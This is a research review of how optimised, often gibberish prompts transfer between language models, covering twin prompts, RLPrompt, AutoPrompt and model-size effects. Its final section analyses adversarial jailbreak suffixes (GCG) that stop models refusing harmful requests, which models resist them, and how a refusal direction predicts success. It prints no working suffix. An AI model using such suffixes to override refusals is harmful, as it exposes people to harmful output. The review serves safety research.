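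Many of the other twins also contain readable words or phrases. One contains "Five examples ofecommon family values" and another "difference between active and regular listening". To illustrate transfer to Gemini Pro, the researchers chose the twin of a prompt about the problems of using AI, and that twin includes "problem", "To use" and "AI". A few, such as "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5.", are fully readable.

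Language models are good at guessing what a garbled message means. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) added random typing errors to translation instructions, without any search, producing prompts such as one that starts "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Models sometimes asked for clarification, but they frequently produced valid translations even when the error probability was 0.7 or higher. The names of the two languages and the sentence to translate stayed legible, which was apparently enough for the models to infer the task. So even if people can't read most of a prompt, that is weak evidence that a model is using more than the parts they can read.

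Neither the main results nor the appendices report a control that tests each twin's recognisable words alone on the same 14 models. If "aerate soil ways" did as well as the full twin, the odd tokens would be contributing nothing to transfer. The researchers also tested only warm-start twins on these models. Cold-start twins have no leftover text, so they would have been more informative.

### Strings that two models can translate back

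Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, ran a test with a better control. They looked for garbled versions of a text from which a model could recover the original:

$$S' = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{M}\sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here *S* is the original text and *x* is a candidate string. *M* ranges over the models used in the search, and *t* ranges over instructions to reconstruct the text, such as a request to translate *x* into natural language.

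This directly rewards strings that preserve the meaning of the original text. A twin search rewards a string only for getting the right replies, which it could do without containing any information for reconstructing the prompt.

Duan and colleagues' search works much like GCG. It starts from the words of the original text in random order, with exclamation marks inserted among them. At each step, it uses gradients from two 2023 models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, to generate candidates. Because the models have different tokenizers, the search converts all the candidates to plain text before scoring them on both models. It then keeps the one with the best total score.

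Using two models should help with transfer. A swap that exploits a quirk of Vicuna will usually not help on Mistral, so it is less likely to have the best total. The same goes for a string that only works when a tokenizer splits it at particular points.

To check the finished strings, the researchers had models translate them back. For the first of their two sets of texts, 56% of the translations were exact, and 86% passed an automatic test of whether the meaning was right. For the second set the figures were 66% and 65%. (The automatic test must have made some mistakes there, because an exact copy always has the right meaning.)

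### Invented companies and school mathematics

Duan and colleagues then gave models a garbled passage followed by a readable question about it. This is easier in one respect than answering a twin, because the request itself is readable.

The researchers made two sets of questions. The first, SynContextQA, is about companies and people that don't exist, so models can't answer from memory. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 short passages, which the researchers sorted into 100 clusters, keeping one passage from each. Most passages have one question about what somebody did and one about who did it. For "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", the questions are which initiative EcoGardens launched and which company launched the initiative. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right keywords.

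The second set, SimGSM8K, consists of 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems. Finding one word in the passage isn't enough here, since the model has to combine several numbers. One of the passages is:

> Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms.

The garbled version begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly . seastar collected the" and continues in the same way. It includes all the numbers, both animals and Carly's name, but no longer makes clear which number belongs to which animal.

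The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly when given the readable passage, the shuffled words and exclamation marks that the search started from, or the optimised string.

| Model | Companies: readable | Companies: shuffled | Companies: optimised | Maths: readable | Maths: shuffled | Maths: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in search) | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
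| Vicuna-7B (used in search) | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| **Average of the five targets** | **98** | **54** | **80** | **88** | **27** | **54** |

With the optimised strings, the five target models kept 82% of their normal accuracy on the company questions and 62% on the mathematics. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that the strings contain features that many different models can use.

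The targets again did better than the source models in one case, the mathematics problems, where they averaged 54% with the optimised strings, while Mistral and Vicuna averaged 31%. As with Gemini, this is probably because most of the targets are stronger models. They also did better on the readable problems, by 88% to 74%.

### How far do shuffled words get a model?

The shuffled strings are the important control, which the twins' transfer test lacked. They contain all the words of the original passage but none of the tokens that the search added. If models answered only by picking out keywords, they should do about as well with the shuffled strings as with the optimised ones.

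The shuffled strings alone give the target models 55% of their normal accuracy on the company questions and 30% on the mathematics problems, so much of the 82% and 62% does not come from the search. The shuffled strings work on the company questions because the wording narrows down the answer. For example, the question about which company launched the initiative repeats nearly everything in the passage except the name, so a model only has to find a word that looks like a company.

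The search raises scores by 26 percentage points on the company questions and 27 on the mathematics. Shuffling the companies' passages lowers the models' scores by 44 points, so the search recovers more than half of the loss. For mathematics, shuffling lowers scores by 61 points, and the search recovers a little under half. These gains are too consistent to be luck, because all five target models improved by at least 20 points on both sets.

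The gain on mathematics depends partly on how the researchers presented the passage. They repeated the test with the passage and the question in separate messages, placing "OK, got it." between them as the model's reply. The gain on the company questions stayed at 26 points (scores rose from 60% to 86%), but the gain on mathematics fell to 18 points (scores rose from 33% to 51%). Llama 3 8B's gain on mathematics fell from 32 points to 9. Its score on the shuffled company passages rose from 29% to 51%, although the words were no easier to understand. So the scores seem to depend both on how a model reacts to a garbled message and on what it can extract from it.

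The ability to use these strings doesn't come from chat training alone. Duan and colleagues also tested the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on the mathematics problems, after showing them eight readable examples. These models solved 38% and 42% of the garbled problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the readable ones. However, this experiment had no shuffled control.

### What did the search add?

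Something in the optimised strings helps models more than the original words in random order do, but it needn't be a feature that people wouldn't recognise. The search rewards strings from which a model can recover the original. It can achieve this by putting some words back in order and adding others with the right meaning. The garbled EcoGardens passage includes this:

> EcoGardenslaz proceeded thus,- sust "able deix um nouvelles packstoff launchedierteutabetLng initiative

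The company comes first and the initiative last, as in the original sentence. "Nouvelles" is French for "new", and *Packstoff* is German for packaging material. A patient reader could more or less reconstruct the sentence. The starfish passage is harder to explain this way, because its words are in no better order than a random shuffle.

Duan and colleagues also tried searches that started without the original words and couldn't add them. They report, without giving figures, that the resulting strings performed much worse. This suggests that a string's performance depends heavily on the original words, although the search may have missed good strings that don't contain them.

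A keyword-only test on the mathematics problems used four of the models. It kept the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens in the readable problem that most affected the output, and deleted the rest. With 70% of the tokens, the models averaged 20%, compared with 52% for the optimised strings. Adding random tokens to the keywords made little difference.

This comparison is biased against the keywords. The 70% version of the starfish problem is "Carly collected7 starfish5 arms each and one seastar arms." It omits the number 14, which the optimised string keeps, so nobody could solve it except by guessing or remembering the problem. The shuffled strings are a better control because they keep all the numbers.

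Memorisation evidently doesn't help the models much when few words are left. When only 30% of the tokens remained ("Carly arms seastar"), all four models scored just 7%. This helps address the concern that garbled prompts might work by triggering recall of the original problems, some of which the models may have memorised because GSM8K has been public since 2021.

### Do the results hold for current models?

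Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either test on 2026 models, so we don't know whether gibberish twins transfer to them. The project page at George Washington University still cites the 2024 paper for its claim about transfer. Nando Tezoh and colleagues, who published in August 2026, didn't try their prompts on a second model.

Batorski and colleagues tested transfer between newer models, but with readable prompts that had nothing to do with the task. They found these prompts on OLMo-3-7B, tried them on two smaller models and concluded that they transfer poorly, though the results are mixed. On school mathematics, the prompt scored 90% on OLMo and 37% on Llama-3.2-1B, but the prompt found on Llama itself scored only 39%, so transfer accounts for little of the drop. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, the transferred prompt scored 38%, well below the 53% for the model's own prompt. On medical questions,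 the transferred prompt came within about two points of the model's own prompt on both smaller models.

The same researchers also made prompts that were gibberish except for a few English words about the answer format. On a set of difficult science questions, these raised Qwen3.5-27B's score to 55%, compared with 41% for the best general-purpose prompt. The researchers report no tests of these prompts on models they were not found on.

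*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers more of the current models, again with readable prompts. The researchers tuned prompts for chess puzzles on one model at a time and tried them on the others. A prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. Tuning helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite the most, but the resulting prompt made five of the seven other models worse. If readable prompts transfer this unreliably between current models, it would be rash to assume that gibberish ones still work on them.

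A repeat of the twins' test would need a shuffled control, because recent models can get a lot of information from shuffled words. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models finished reasoning for competition mathematics problems, with the words in random order, and had them extract the answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 90%. Replacing the words with random ones reduced it to below 3%. Shuffling tokens instead of whole words reduced it to about 1% for OLMo-3.1-32B and 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. A fair control should therefore keep words intact.

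Shuffled words may help less with solving Carly's starfish problem than with extracting an answer from finished reasoning, which is easier. But if current models could answer most questions from shuffled passages, searching for better strings could raise the score only a little, and a high score with optimised strings would be poor evidence of any shared feature beyond the words themselves.

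## Do gibberish prompts made for a task also transfer, and does model size matter?

A task prompt only has to get right answers from a model, whereas a twin has to reproduce the whole output distribution of a readable prompt. In tests on models from 2019 to 2022, gibberish prompts for judging film reviews often worked nearly as well on other models as prompts made for those models. Gibberish prompts for retrieving facts lost more accuracy when transferred. Researchers have reported opposite effects of model size, mostly because they compared a prompt's results on the target model with its results on the source model, rather than with the results of prompts made for the target.

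### How RLPrompt writes a prompt

AutoPrompt and GCG edit an existing string, while RLPrompt (Deng et al., 2022) trains a small network to generate prompts from scratch. The network is distilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model from 2019, with a 3.1-million-parameter layer inserted just before the output. Training changes only the inserted layer and leaves distilGPT-2's own weights frozen.

To write a prompt, the network gives every token a probability of coming first and draws one. It repeats this for each following position until the prompt has two or five tokens. The finished prompt goes to a second frozen model, which does the task. For sentiment, that model receives a sentence from a film review, then the prompt, then a blank. Its answer is "great" or "terrible", whichever has the higher probability of filling the blank.

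The reward is based on the probability of the right word minus that of the most likely wrong word. Deng and colleagues multiply this difference by 200 if the model answers correctly and by 180 if it doesn't. Suppose "great" has a probability of 0.7 and "terrible" 0.3. The reward is then 0.4 × 200 = 80 for a positive review and −0.4 × 180 = −72 for a negative one. The researchers use a larger multiplier for right answers to discourage prompts that make the model very confident of one answer whatever the review says.

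A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the inserted layer to make the tokens in well-rewarded prompts more likely. Training takes 6,000 rounds for two-token prompts and 12,000 for five-token ones. Afterwards the researchers keep the best prompts and discard the layer. The method never uses the task model's gradients, so in principle it also works on a model whose internals are secret.

Raw rewards can mislead the training because some inputs are easier than others. This matters most in the researchers' other task, which is to rewrite a negative review as a positive one (or the reverse) while keeping its content. They therefore compare each prompt's reward with the rewards of other prompts on the same input:

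$$z(p, x) = \frac{R_x(p) - \text{mean}_{p'}\,R_x(p')}{\text{stdev}_{p'}\,R_x(p')}$$

Here *R<sub>x</sub>*(*p*) is the reward of prompt *p* on input *x*, and *p*′ runs over the prompts in the batch. Suppose a prompt scores 80 on an easy sentence, where the batch averages 85, and 40 on a hard one, where the batch averages 30. If the standard deviation is 5 both times, the normalised rewards are −1 and +2, so the prompt gets credit only for the hard sentence. Training easily collapsed without this normalisation.

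On seven classification tasks, with 16 training examples per class, RoBERTa-large averaged 75.8% with RLPrompt's five-token prompts and 68.6% with handwritten ones.

### Are readable prompts worse?

Most of the prompts that RLPrompt finds are gibberish. This one makes GPT-2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, turn negative reviews into positive ones:

> Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either

Deng and colleagues also tested whether readable prompts could do as well. They ran the search again, limiting each token to the 20 that GPT-2 rated most likely to come next, which produced prompts such as "I love my life (". Reviews rewritten with the gibberish prompts averaged 61 out of 100 on a combined score for content, sentiment and grammar, compared with 47 for the fluent prompts.

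The restriction clearly hurt the search, but readable prompts are not necessarily worse in general. One handwritten prompt, which introduces "a rewrite of the text, which is more positive", scored 62.3, compared with 62.8 for the best gibberish prompt. The handwritten prompt is far longer than five tokens, so the restricted search could not have produced it.

In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) searched for sentiment prompts on GPT-2-large and found that a preference for fluent text can help. A gibberish prompt containing "disgusting" and "Rated" scored 87.6% on film reviews, and the fragment *Kubrick, "The Shining* scored 87.5%. Among ten-token prompts, a penalty for unlikely text raised average accuracy from 87.6% to 88.9% on film reviews and from 75.3% to 86.4% on product reviews. But the typical film-review prompt found with the penalty had a perplexity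 of about 19,000, so most of these prompts can't have been very readable.

Shi and colleagues found that effective prompts relate to the topic and correct the model's bias towards one of the answer words. This may explain why a film director's name helps even though it is not an instruction. They measured the bias by giving GPT-2-large the neutral text "This is a movie review" and checking how evenly it divided probability between the positive and the negative word. The division was usually more even with an effective prompt than with a handwritten prompt or none. A word such as "disappointing" may help by offsetting a preference for the positive word.

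This suggests that a prompt could transfer between two models by correcting a bias they share, without specifying the task.

Gibberish can also improve results on somewhat newer models. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, deleted tokens from readable prompts and kept the deletions that raised accuracy. InstructGPT, a 2022 model, scored 86.7% on a set of arithmetic problems with the shortened prompt "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", up from 81.5% with the full sentence. The method also improved results on Llama 3, from 2024. Wang and colleagues write that the effect generalises across models, by which they mean that deleting tokens helps on many models. This doesn't show that a prompt shortened for one model works on another.

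### Sentiment prompts on seven models

To test transfer, Deng and colleagues used three sizes of RoBERTa and four sizes of GPT-2 to find two-token sentiment prompts, then tried each set on all seven models. The table shows the percentage of film reviews that the models classified correctly, with scores on the source models in bold.

| Found on | DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | DistilGPT-2 | GPT-2-small | GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-large |
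|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa | **78.5** | 79.5 | 77.2 | 65.5 | 59.3 | 61.4 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.3 | **88.2** | 89.9 | 67.7 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.8 | 84.6 | **90.7** | 68.8 | 75.9 | 80.9 | 78.8 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 82.5 | **72.2** | 75.3 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2-small | 79.3 | 80.9 | 86.7 | 66.7 | **80.5** | 75.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-2-medium | 74.3 | 79.9 | 90.5 | 72.9 | 73.4 | **82.1** | 85.5 |
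| GPT-2-large | 69.0 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 65.5 | 69.6 | 82.5 | **88.1** |

(The original caption puts the source models in the columns, but the axis labels put them in the rows. The axis labels must be right, because the researchers write that RoBERTa-base prompts do at least as well on RoBERTa-large.)

The transferred prompts averaged 76.4%, compared with 82.9% for prompts made for the target model. Some worked across quite different designs. RoBERTa-base prompts scored 87.8% on GPT-2-large, almost as high as that model's own prompts, even though RoBERTa fills blanks using the text on both sides and GPT-2 reads only from left to right. But DistilRoBERTa prompts scored only 59.8% on GPT-2-large, where guessing would score about 50%.

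Deng and colleagues took these results as evidence of structures that the models share, but some of the shared structure may be ordinary English. Their sentiment prompts often contained emphatic words such as "absolutely", "totally" and "downright", and they then wrote some prompts by hand from these words. "Absolutely" alone scored 91.7% on RoBERTa-large and 87.8% on GPT-2-large, about the same as the two-token prompts that the search had found for those models. This makes sense because the prompt comes just before the blank, where "absolutely" leads naturally to "great" or "terrible".

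This explanation doesn't fit every result. Repeating the word, as in "Absolutely Absolutely", cut GPT-2-large's score to 72.3%, though the meaning is the same. For sorting news stories by topic, the string "imentariesariesaryary" reached 80% on RoBERTa-large, against 76.9% for the handwritten prompt. The researchers don't report trying that string on another model, which would have been a much better test of transfer without meaning.

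The grid also lacks scores for each model without a prompt. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), GPT-2-large classified 80.8% of the same kind of reviews correctly with only a fixed template around the blank. With the template that Shi and colleagues used, it scored 66.5%. So the 75.4% that GPT-2-large scored with distilGPT-2's prompts could be better or worse than its score without a prompt.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* searched for prompts on GPT-2-large and tried them on larger models. Prompts found without a fluency penalty helped OPT-6.7B, a 2022 model with about nine times as many parameters, more than they helped GPT-2-large. They raised OPT-6.7B's accuracy by 13 points, from 58.7% to 71.7%, and GPT-2-large's by 7 points, to 88.1%. The paper concludes that prompts found with a fluency penalty transfer better, but the two versions of its method differed by at most 2.2 points, which is less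 than the margins of error.

For rewriting reviews, Deng and colleagues did include a baseline of prompts made of five random tokens. Every transferred prompt beat this baseline on every size of GPT-2. The handwritten prompts did worse than all the optimised ones on the two smallest models but generally better on the two largest.

### Fact retrieval on fifteen models

Film reviews need only one prompt for the whole task, and a single well-chosen word may be enough. Fact retrieval is harder because each kind of fact needs its own prompt. Rakotonirina and colleagues (2023) used AutoPrompt to find a five-token prompt for each of 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. The model then had to complete facts of that kind, such as answering "Florence" when given "Dante".

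BERT-base, a 2018 model, had the best prompts and answered 50.1% of the questions correctly with them. The same prompts scored 47.0% on BERT-large, but 32.3% on T5-large and 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2. They averaged 26.9% across all 15 models. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score the same, but would require knowing that answer in advance.

This makes transfer look like a failure, but much of the drop comes from the target models. T5-large gets only 42.0% with prompts found on T5-large itself, and the smallest GPT-2 gets 11.4% with its own. On the 14 models other than BERT-base, the averages were as follows:

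| Prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Handwritten | 21.1% |
| Gibberish found on BERT-base | 25.2% |
| Gibberish found on the target model | 31.6% |

So the prompts made for BERT-base kept about two fifths of the advantage that tailor-made gibberish has over handwritten prompts. They beat the handwritten prompts on 12 of the 14 models. The study also used a harder test that left out facts a model might guess from a name, such as an Italian birthplace from an Italian-sounding name. The pattern on this test was similar but the scores were lower, with the BERT-base prompts scoring 39.8% on BERT-base and 19.9% on average.

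### Using two models in the search

AutoPrompt, like GCG, shortlists replacement tokens and then tests them. Rakotonirina and colleagues changed it to use one model for the shortlist and another for the testing, to keep prompts from relying on one model's quirks.

When BERT-base generated the shortlist and T5-large selected from it, average accuracy over the 15 models rose from 26.9% to 29.5%, but accuracy on BERT-base fell from 50.1% to 41.1%. On the 13 models not used in the search, the average rose from 24.7% to 27.4%, and 11 of them improved. T5-large scored 44.5%, more than with the prompts found on T5-large alone, perhaps because BERT-base generates better candidates.

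Other pairings did less well. When GPT-2-medium picked from BERT-base's shortlist, the average was 27.0%, hardly any improvement. When it picked from T5-large's shortlist, the average was 16.0%, lower than for either model alone. Using two models doesn't guarantee a general prompt, at least when only one of them can propose tokens. In the search by Duan and colleagues, both models proposed tokens and both picked among them.

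### What do the more general prompts have in common?

The prompts from the two-model search look much like those from a single-model search. For the relation between a product and its manufacturer, BERT-base alone produced "isn altitudes binary marketed by", while BERT-base and T5-large together produced "devised by billion fielding maker". Both contain words that hint at the relation.

Rakotonirina and colleagues expected general prompts to contain more real words, since tokenizers may split an invented word at different points. They also expected these prompts to depend less on word order and to be closer in meaning to handwritten prompts. The table compares the two sets of prompts. The last row gives a t-score for how much closer a gibberish prompt is to the handwritten prompt for the same relation than to those for other relations.

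| | BERT-base alone | BERT-base and T5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on 15 models | 26.9% | 29.5% |
| Real English words | 81.7% | 86.0% |
| Share of accuracy kept after shuffling the tokens | 23% | 28% |
| Closeness in meaning to handwritten prompts | 5.3 | 3.3 |

The first two expectations seem to hold, but the third fails. The more general prompts were less like the handwritten ones, which might suggest that transfer depends on something other than meaning. None of the three results is very secure.

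The prompts from BERT-base and GPT-2-medium contained the most real words (88.6%) but were barely more general than those from BERT-base alone. As the researchers point out, using real words evidently isn't enough to make a prompt general.

With their words shuffled, both sets of prompts scored 11.5% on BERT-base. The two-model prompts kept a larger share of their accuracy only because they started with a lower accuracy, so this is weak evidence that they depend less on word order.

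The result for meaning comes from comparing only two of the study's six sets of prompts. Across all six, the sets closer in meaning to handwritten prompts tended to do better on models that the search hadn't used. The correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.7, but six points are too few to rely on. The researchers also reported a correlation above 0.9 between closeness in meaning and accuracy on the source model. On balance, the study supports the idea that prompts with more recognisable meaning work better on both the source model and other models.

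The researchers' fourth expectation was that general prompts spread their information more evenly over their tokens. This concerns the importance of the last token, which a later section covers.

### Does it help to search on a small model or a large one?

Many researchers believe that prompts found on small models also work on large ones, which would let people search for prompts using less compute. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, from October 2026, describes this as an established pattern and says that prompts work less well when moved from large models to smaller ones. Deng and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2022.

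Melamed and colleagues found the opposite with twins. They used seven sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which had all trained on the same text in the same order. On each size, they made twins of 100 sentences, beginning from a cold start, and then measured the KL distance between each sentence and its twin on the other sizes. They expressed transfer as a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{KL distance on the target model}}{\text{KL distance on the source model}}$$

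A ratio of 1 means the twin fits as well on the target as on the source, and a higher ratio means it fits worse on the target. Twins from the 70-million-parameter model averaged 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the largest, a ratio of 2.14. Twins from the largest model averaged 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest, a ratio of 0.91. The researchers concluded that twins transfer very well from large models to small ones and less well in the other direction.

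Both comparisons use the score on the source model as the baseline, so they mix the effect of transfer with differences between the models. A larger model usually classifies more reviews correctly whatever the prompt, which makes small-to-large transfer look better. But KL distances tend to be greater on larger Pythia models, even for twins made on those models, which makes small-to-large transfer look worse. It isn't clear why the distances grow, but a larger model's replies may depend more closely on the details of the prompt.

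A fairer baseline for a transferred prompt is the target model's score with prompts made for it. Using this baseline can reverse which direction of transfer looks better, even for one pair of models. GPT-2-large's prompts fall from 88.1% to 65.5% when moved to distilGPT-2, while distilGPT-2's prompts rise from 72.2% to 75.4% when moved to GPT-2-large. By change in score, transfer from small to large looks far better. Against the fairer baseline, transfer from large to small looks better, because GPT-2-large's prompts score only 6.7 points below distilGPT-2's own prompts on distilGPT-2, while distilGPT-2's prompts score 12.7 points below GPT-2-large's own on GPT-2-large.

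The next table does the same for every pair of sizes within a family. The first two rows use the sentiment grid, and the last two use the average KL distances that Melamed and colleagues published.

| Measure of transfer | Small to large | Large to small |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy from the source model | +1.4 points | −12.8 points |
| Difference in accuracy from the target's own prompts | −6.8 points | −4.6 points |
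| KL distance divided by that on the source model | 1.56 | 1.02 |
| KL distance divided by that of the target's own twins | 1.25 | 1.24 |

The two experiments give strongly conflicting results when the source model is the baseline. When the target model's own prompts are the baseline, direction hardly matters for the twins, and the sentiment prompts transfer slightly better from large models to small ones, which is the opposite of what Deng and colleagues concluded.

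Anyone who only wants the prompt that will score highest on a large model can ignore the source model's score, and a prompt from a small model, which takes little compute to make, may be good enough. But finding out what two models have in common requires separating the prompt's effect from the target model's ability, and only the second and fourth rows do this.

The Pythia twins were also poor matches on the models they were made for. Their average distances from the original sentences ranged from 13 to 21, while the researchers' 2025 study discarded any twin beyond 10. Without knowing how far an unrelated string lies from the originals on each model, we can't tell whether a distance of 28.5 means a partial match or none.

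The size gap between two models seems to matter more than which one is larger. Twins from the 6.9-billion-parameter model were 18% further from the originals than the target's own twins on the next size down, and 35% further on the smallest model. Twins from the smallest model were 28% further on the next size up and 44% further on the largest. The best sources were middle-sized, with 1 or 1.4 billion parameters. The sentiment prompts follow a similar pattern, since those from RoBERTa-base and GPT-2-medium lost the least in transfer of any in their model families. This may be because a middle-sized model is never very far in size from the others.

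### Why did AutoPrompt's losses grow with size?

Rakotonirina and colleagues did use the target model's own prompts as the baseline, and they still found an effect of size. The larger the source model, the more accuracy its prompts lost on other models, with a correlation of 0.6. The researchers had no clear explanation for this effect.

Perhaps AutoPrompt works poorly on the larger models in the study. The largest, GPT-2-xl, has 1.5 billion parameters and scored only 15.4% with the prompts made for it, compared with 17.0% for handwritten ones. GPT-2-large scored 12.9% with its own prompts, also less than with handwritten ones. Prompts that do this badly on their source model are unlikely to do well on another, so these results are weak evidence about how well a good prompt from a large model would transfer. The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of design, because two of the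 three largest models were GPT-2 models, which did badly at fact retrieval in general.

### Size effects in newer models

More recent tests use mostly readable prompts, so they can't settle the question for gibberish, but their results also depend on the choice of baseline. *PMPO* (2025) optimised prompts for a puzzle that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the start. A prompt from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 86.0% on Llama-3.1-8B but 58.0% on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The paper concluded that prompts from large models often get worse on small ones. But the small model's own prompt also scored 58.0% on that model, so switching to the large model's prompt didn't lower the score in this case. The small model's prompt scored 70.8% on Llama, 9 points below Llama's own prompt.

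High accuracy after a transfer may also mean only that the prompt had little effect. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) for 11 models and tried each prompt on the other models. The task was to judge whether one statement follows from another. Compared with the target model's ordinary system prompt, a transferred prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average and left about 90% of the answers unchanged. Someone who saw only the accuracy after transfer could easily have mistaken this for success.

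Two other studies from 2026 found no consistent effect of model size. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* cut worked examples to as few tokens as possible on six models. The prompt from the largest, Qwen-2.5-72b, transferred less well than the one from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. At the most predictable output setting, the prompt from Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five other models.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports a more successful transfer of ten system prompts meant to make creative answers more varied. The researchers found the prompts on Qwen3-1.7B and used them unchanged on two much larger Qwen3 models. On both, the prompts improved all six measures of variety and novelty compared with using no such prompts. The gains were larger than on Qwen3-1.7B for the 30-billion-parameter model, but smaller for the 32-billion-parameter model. The two larger models are nearly the same size but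 differ in design, so size can't explain the difference between their gains.

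## Do adversarial suffixes carry over to other models?

An adversarial suffix is an optimised string, usually gibberish, that someone appends to a harmful request to stop a model from refusing it. These suffixes carry over to some models and have no effect on others, depending largely on how the target model learned to refuse. A suffix also needs to do less than a twin, because the readable request is still in the prompt and only the refusal has to change.

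"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", which introduced GCG in 2023, reported that suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial ones. This led many people to believe that such suffixes transfer universally.

### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this belief on 13 open chat models from 2023 and 2024 in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), where "trigger" means a suffix. They measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Suffixes from the source models used in 2023 had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling, the average rise was zero.

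The paper's title is stronger than its findings, and the researchers changed it for the journal version. They claim that most searches fail to find a good suffix, and that a suffix found on one set of models doesn't work on most others. They don't rule out that some suffix might work on the resistant models. They reproduced the 2023 result for GPT-3.5-turbo but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Failures on commercial models are hard to interpret, because the developers may have blocked known attacks or added filters.

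Measured transfer also depends on how researchers count successes. The 2023 study checked replies for set phrases, while Meade and colleagues used a model trained to recognise harmful text. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) warns that weak judges often overestimate transfer by counting any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, found that transfer varied even more among 16 open models that handle both images and text. They searched for suffixes on two models at a time and tested them on the other 14, without images. The same suffix could work on every request to one model and on none to another. Transfer seemed somewhat stronger between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image component made little or no difference.

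### How the target learned to refuse

Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling, the resistant models in the 13-model study, had all gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. The other models had learned to refuse only through fine-tuning on example answers. Suffixes often transferred to these models, though some, such as OpenChat-3.5-7B, resisted.

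These models differ in many other ways, so Meade and colleagues also made three models by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2 7B. They trained one on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, and without a suffix it seemed almost as safe as that model, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of harmful requests. But a search for suffixes run directly on any of the three models broke its refusals faster and more often than a search on Llama 2 7B Chat did.

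Transferred suffixes showed the same difference. They often worked on the model whose training data included a few hundred safety examples, but almost never on Llama 2 7B Chat. Both models started from the same base model and share its vocabulary, so they probably process gibberish in much the same way. The difference more likely arises because Llama 2 7B Chat's refusals are harder to override. Preference optimisation itself may not be the cause, because Llama 2 7B Chat also had far more safety training.

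Suffixes found on the resistant models didn't transfer consistently either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. But this is a weak test of transfer, because many of the suffixes barely worked on the models they were found on. Those found on Llama 2 13B Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

### Changing a behaviour or conveying a request

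A twin replaces the readable prompt, so it has to convey the instruction itself. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil." fails if the target model doesn't infer soil, aeration and the number two from it. A suffix follows a request that the model can already read, so it only has to make the model comply instead of refusing. Picking one instruction out of the hundred in Melamed and colleagues' transfer test would take nearly seven yes-or-no choices, whereas switching from refusing to complying takes one.

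Meade and colleagues found that the same suffix can work with unrelated requests on the fine-tuned models, as expected if suffixes carry little content. They made suffixes using 25 harmful requests and tried them on other sets, including requests for hate speech and requests about controversial topics. The suffixes worked on most of these sets nearly as well as on the original requests. Some suffixes even failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others.

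This difference also means that a suffix's failure to transfer is weak evidence that models interpret gibberish differently. Llama 2 7B Chat gave faithful answers to 64 of the 100 twins that Melamed and colleagues found on Vicuna-7B, but the suffixes that Meade and colleagues found on Vicuna-7B had no effect on it. The two studies may have used different releases of Vicuna, and they measured success differently. Even so, Llama 2 7B Chat evidently responds to gibberish found on Vicuna when the request gives it no reason to refuse.

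### Which measurements predict success?

Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal state largely controls refusal. At a given layer, the state is a long list of numbers. Researchers average it over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{a}_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{a}_{\text{harmless}})$$

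Adding this refusal direction to the state makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction to define three measurements. One is how far a request points along the direction before anyone adds a suffix. Another is the push, meaning how far the suffix moves the state back along it:

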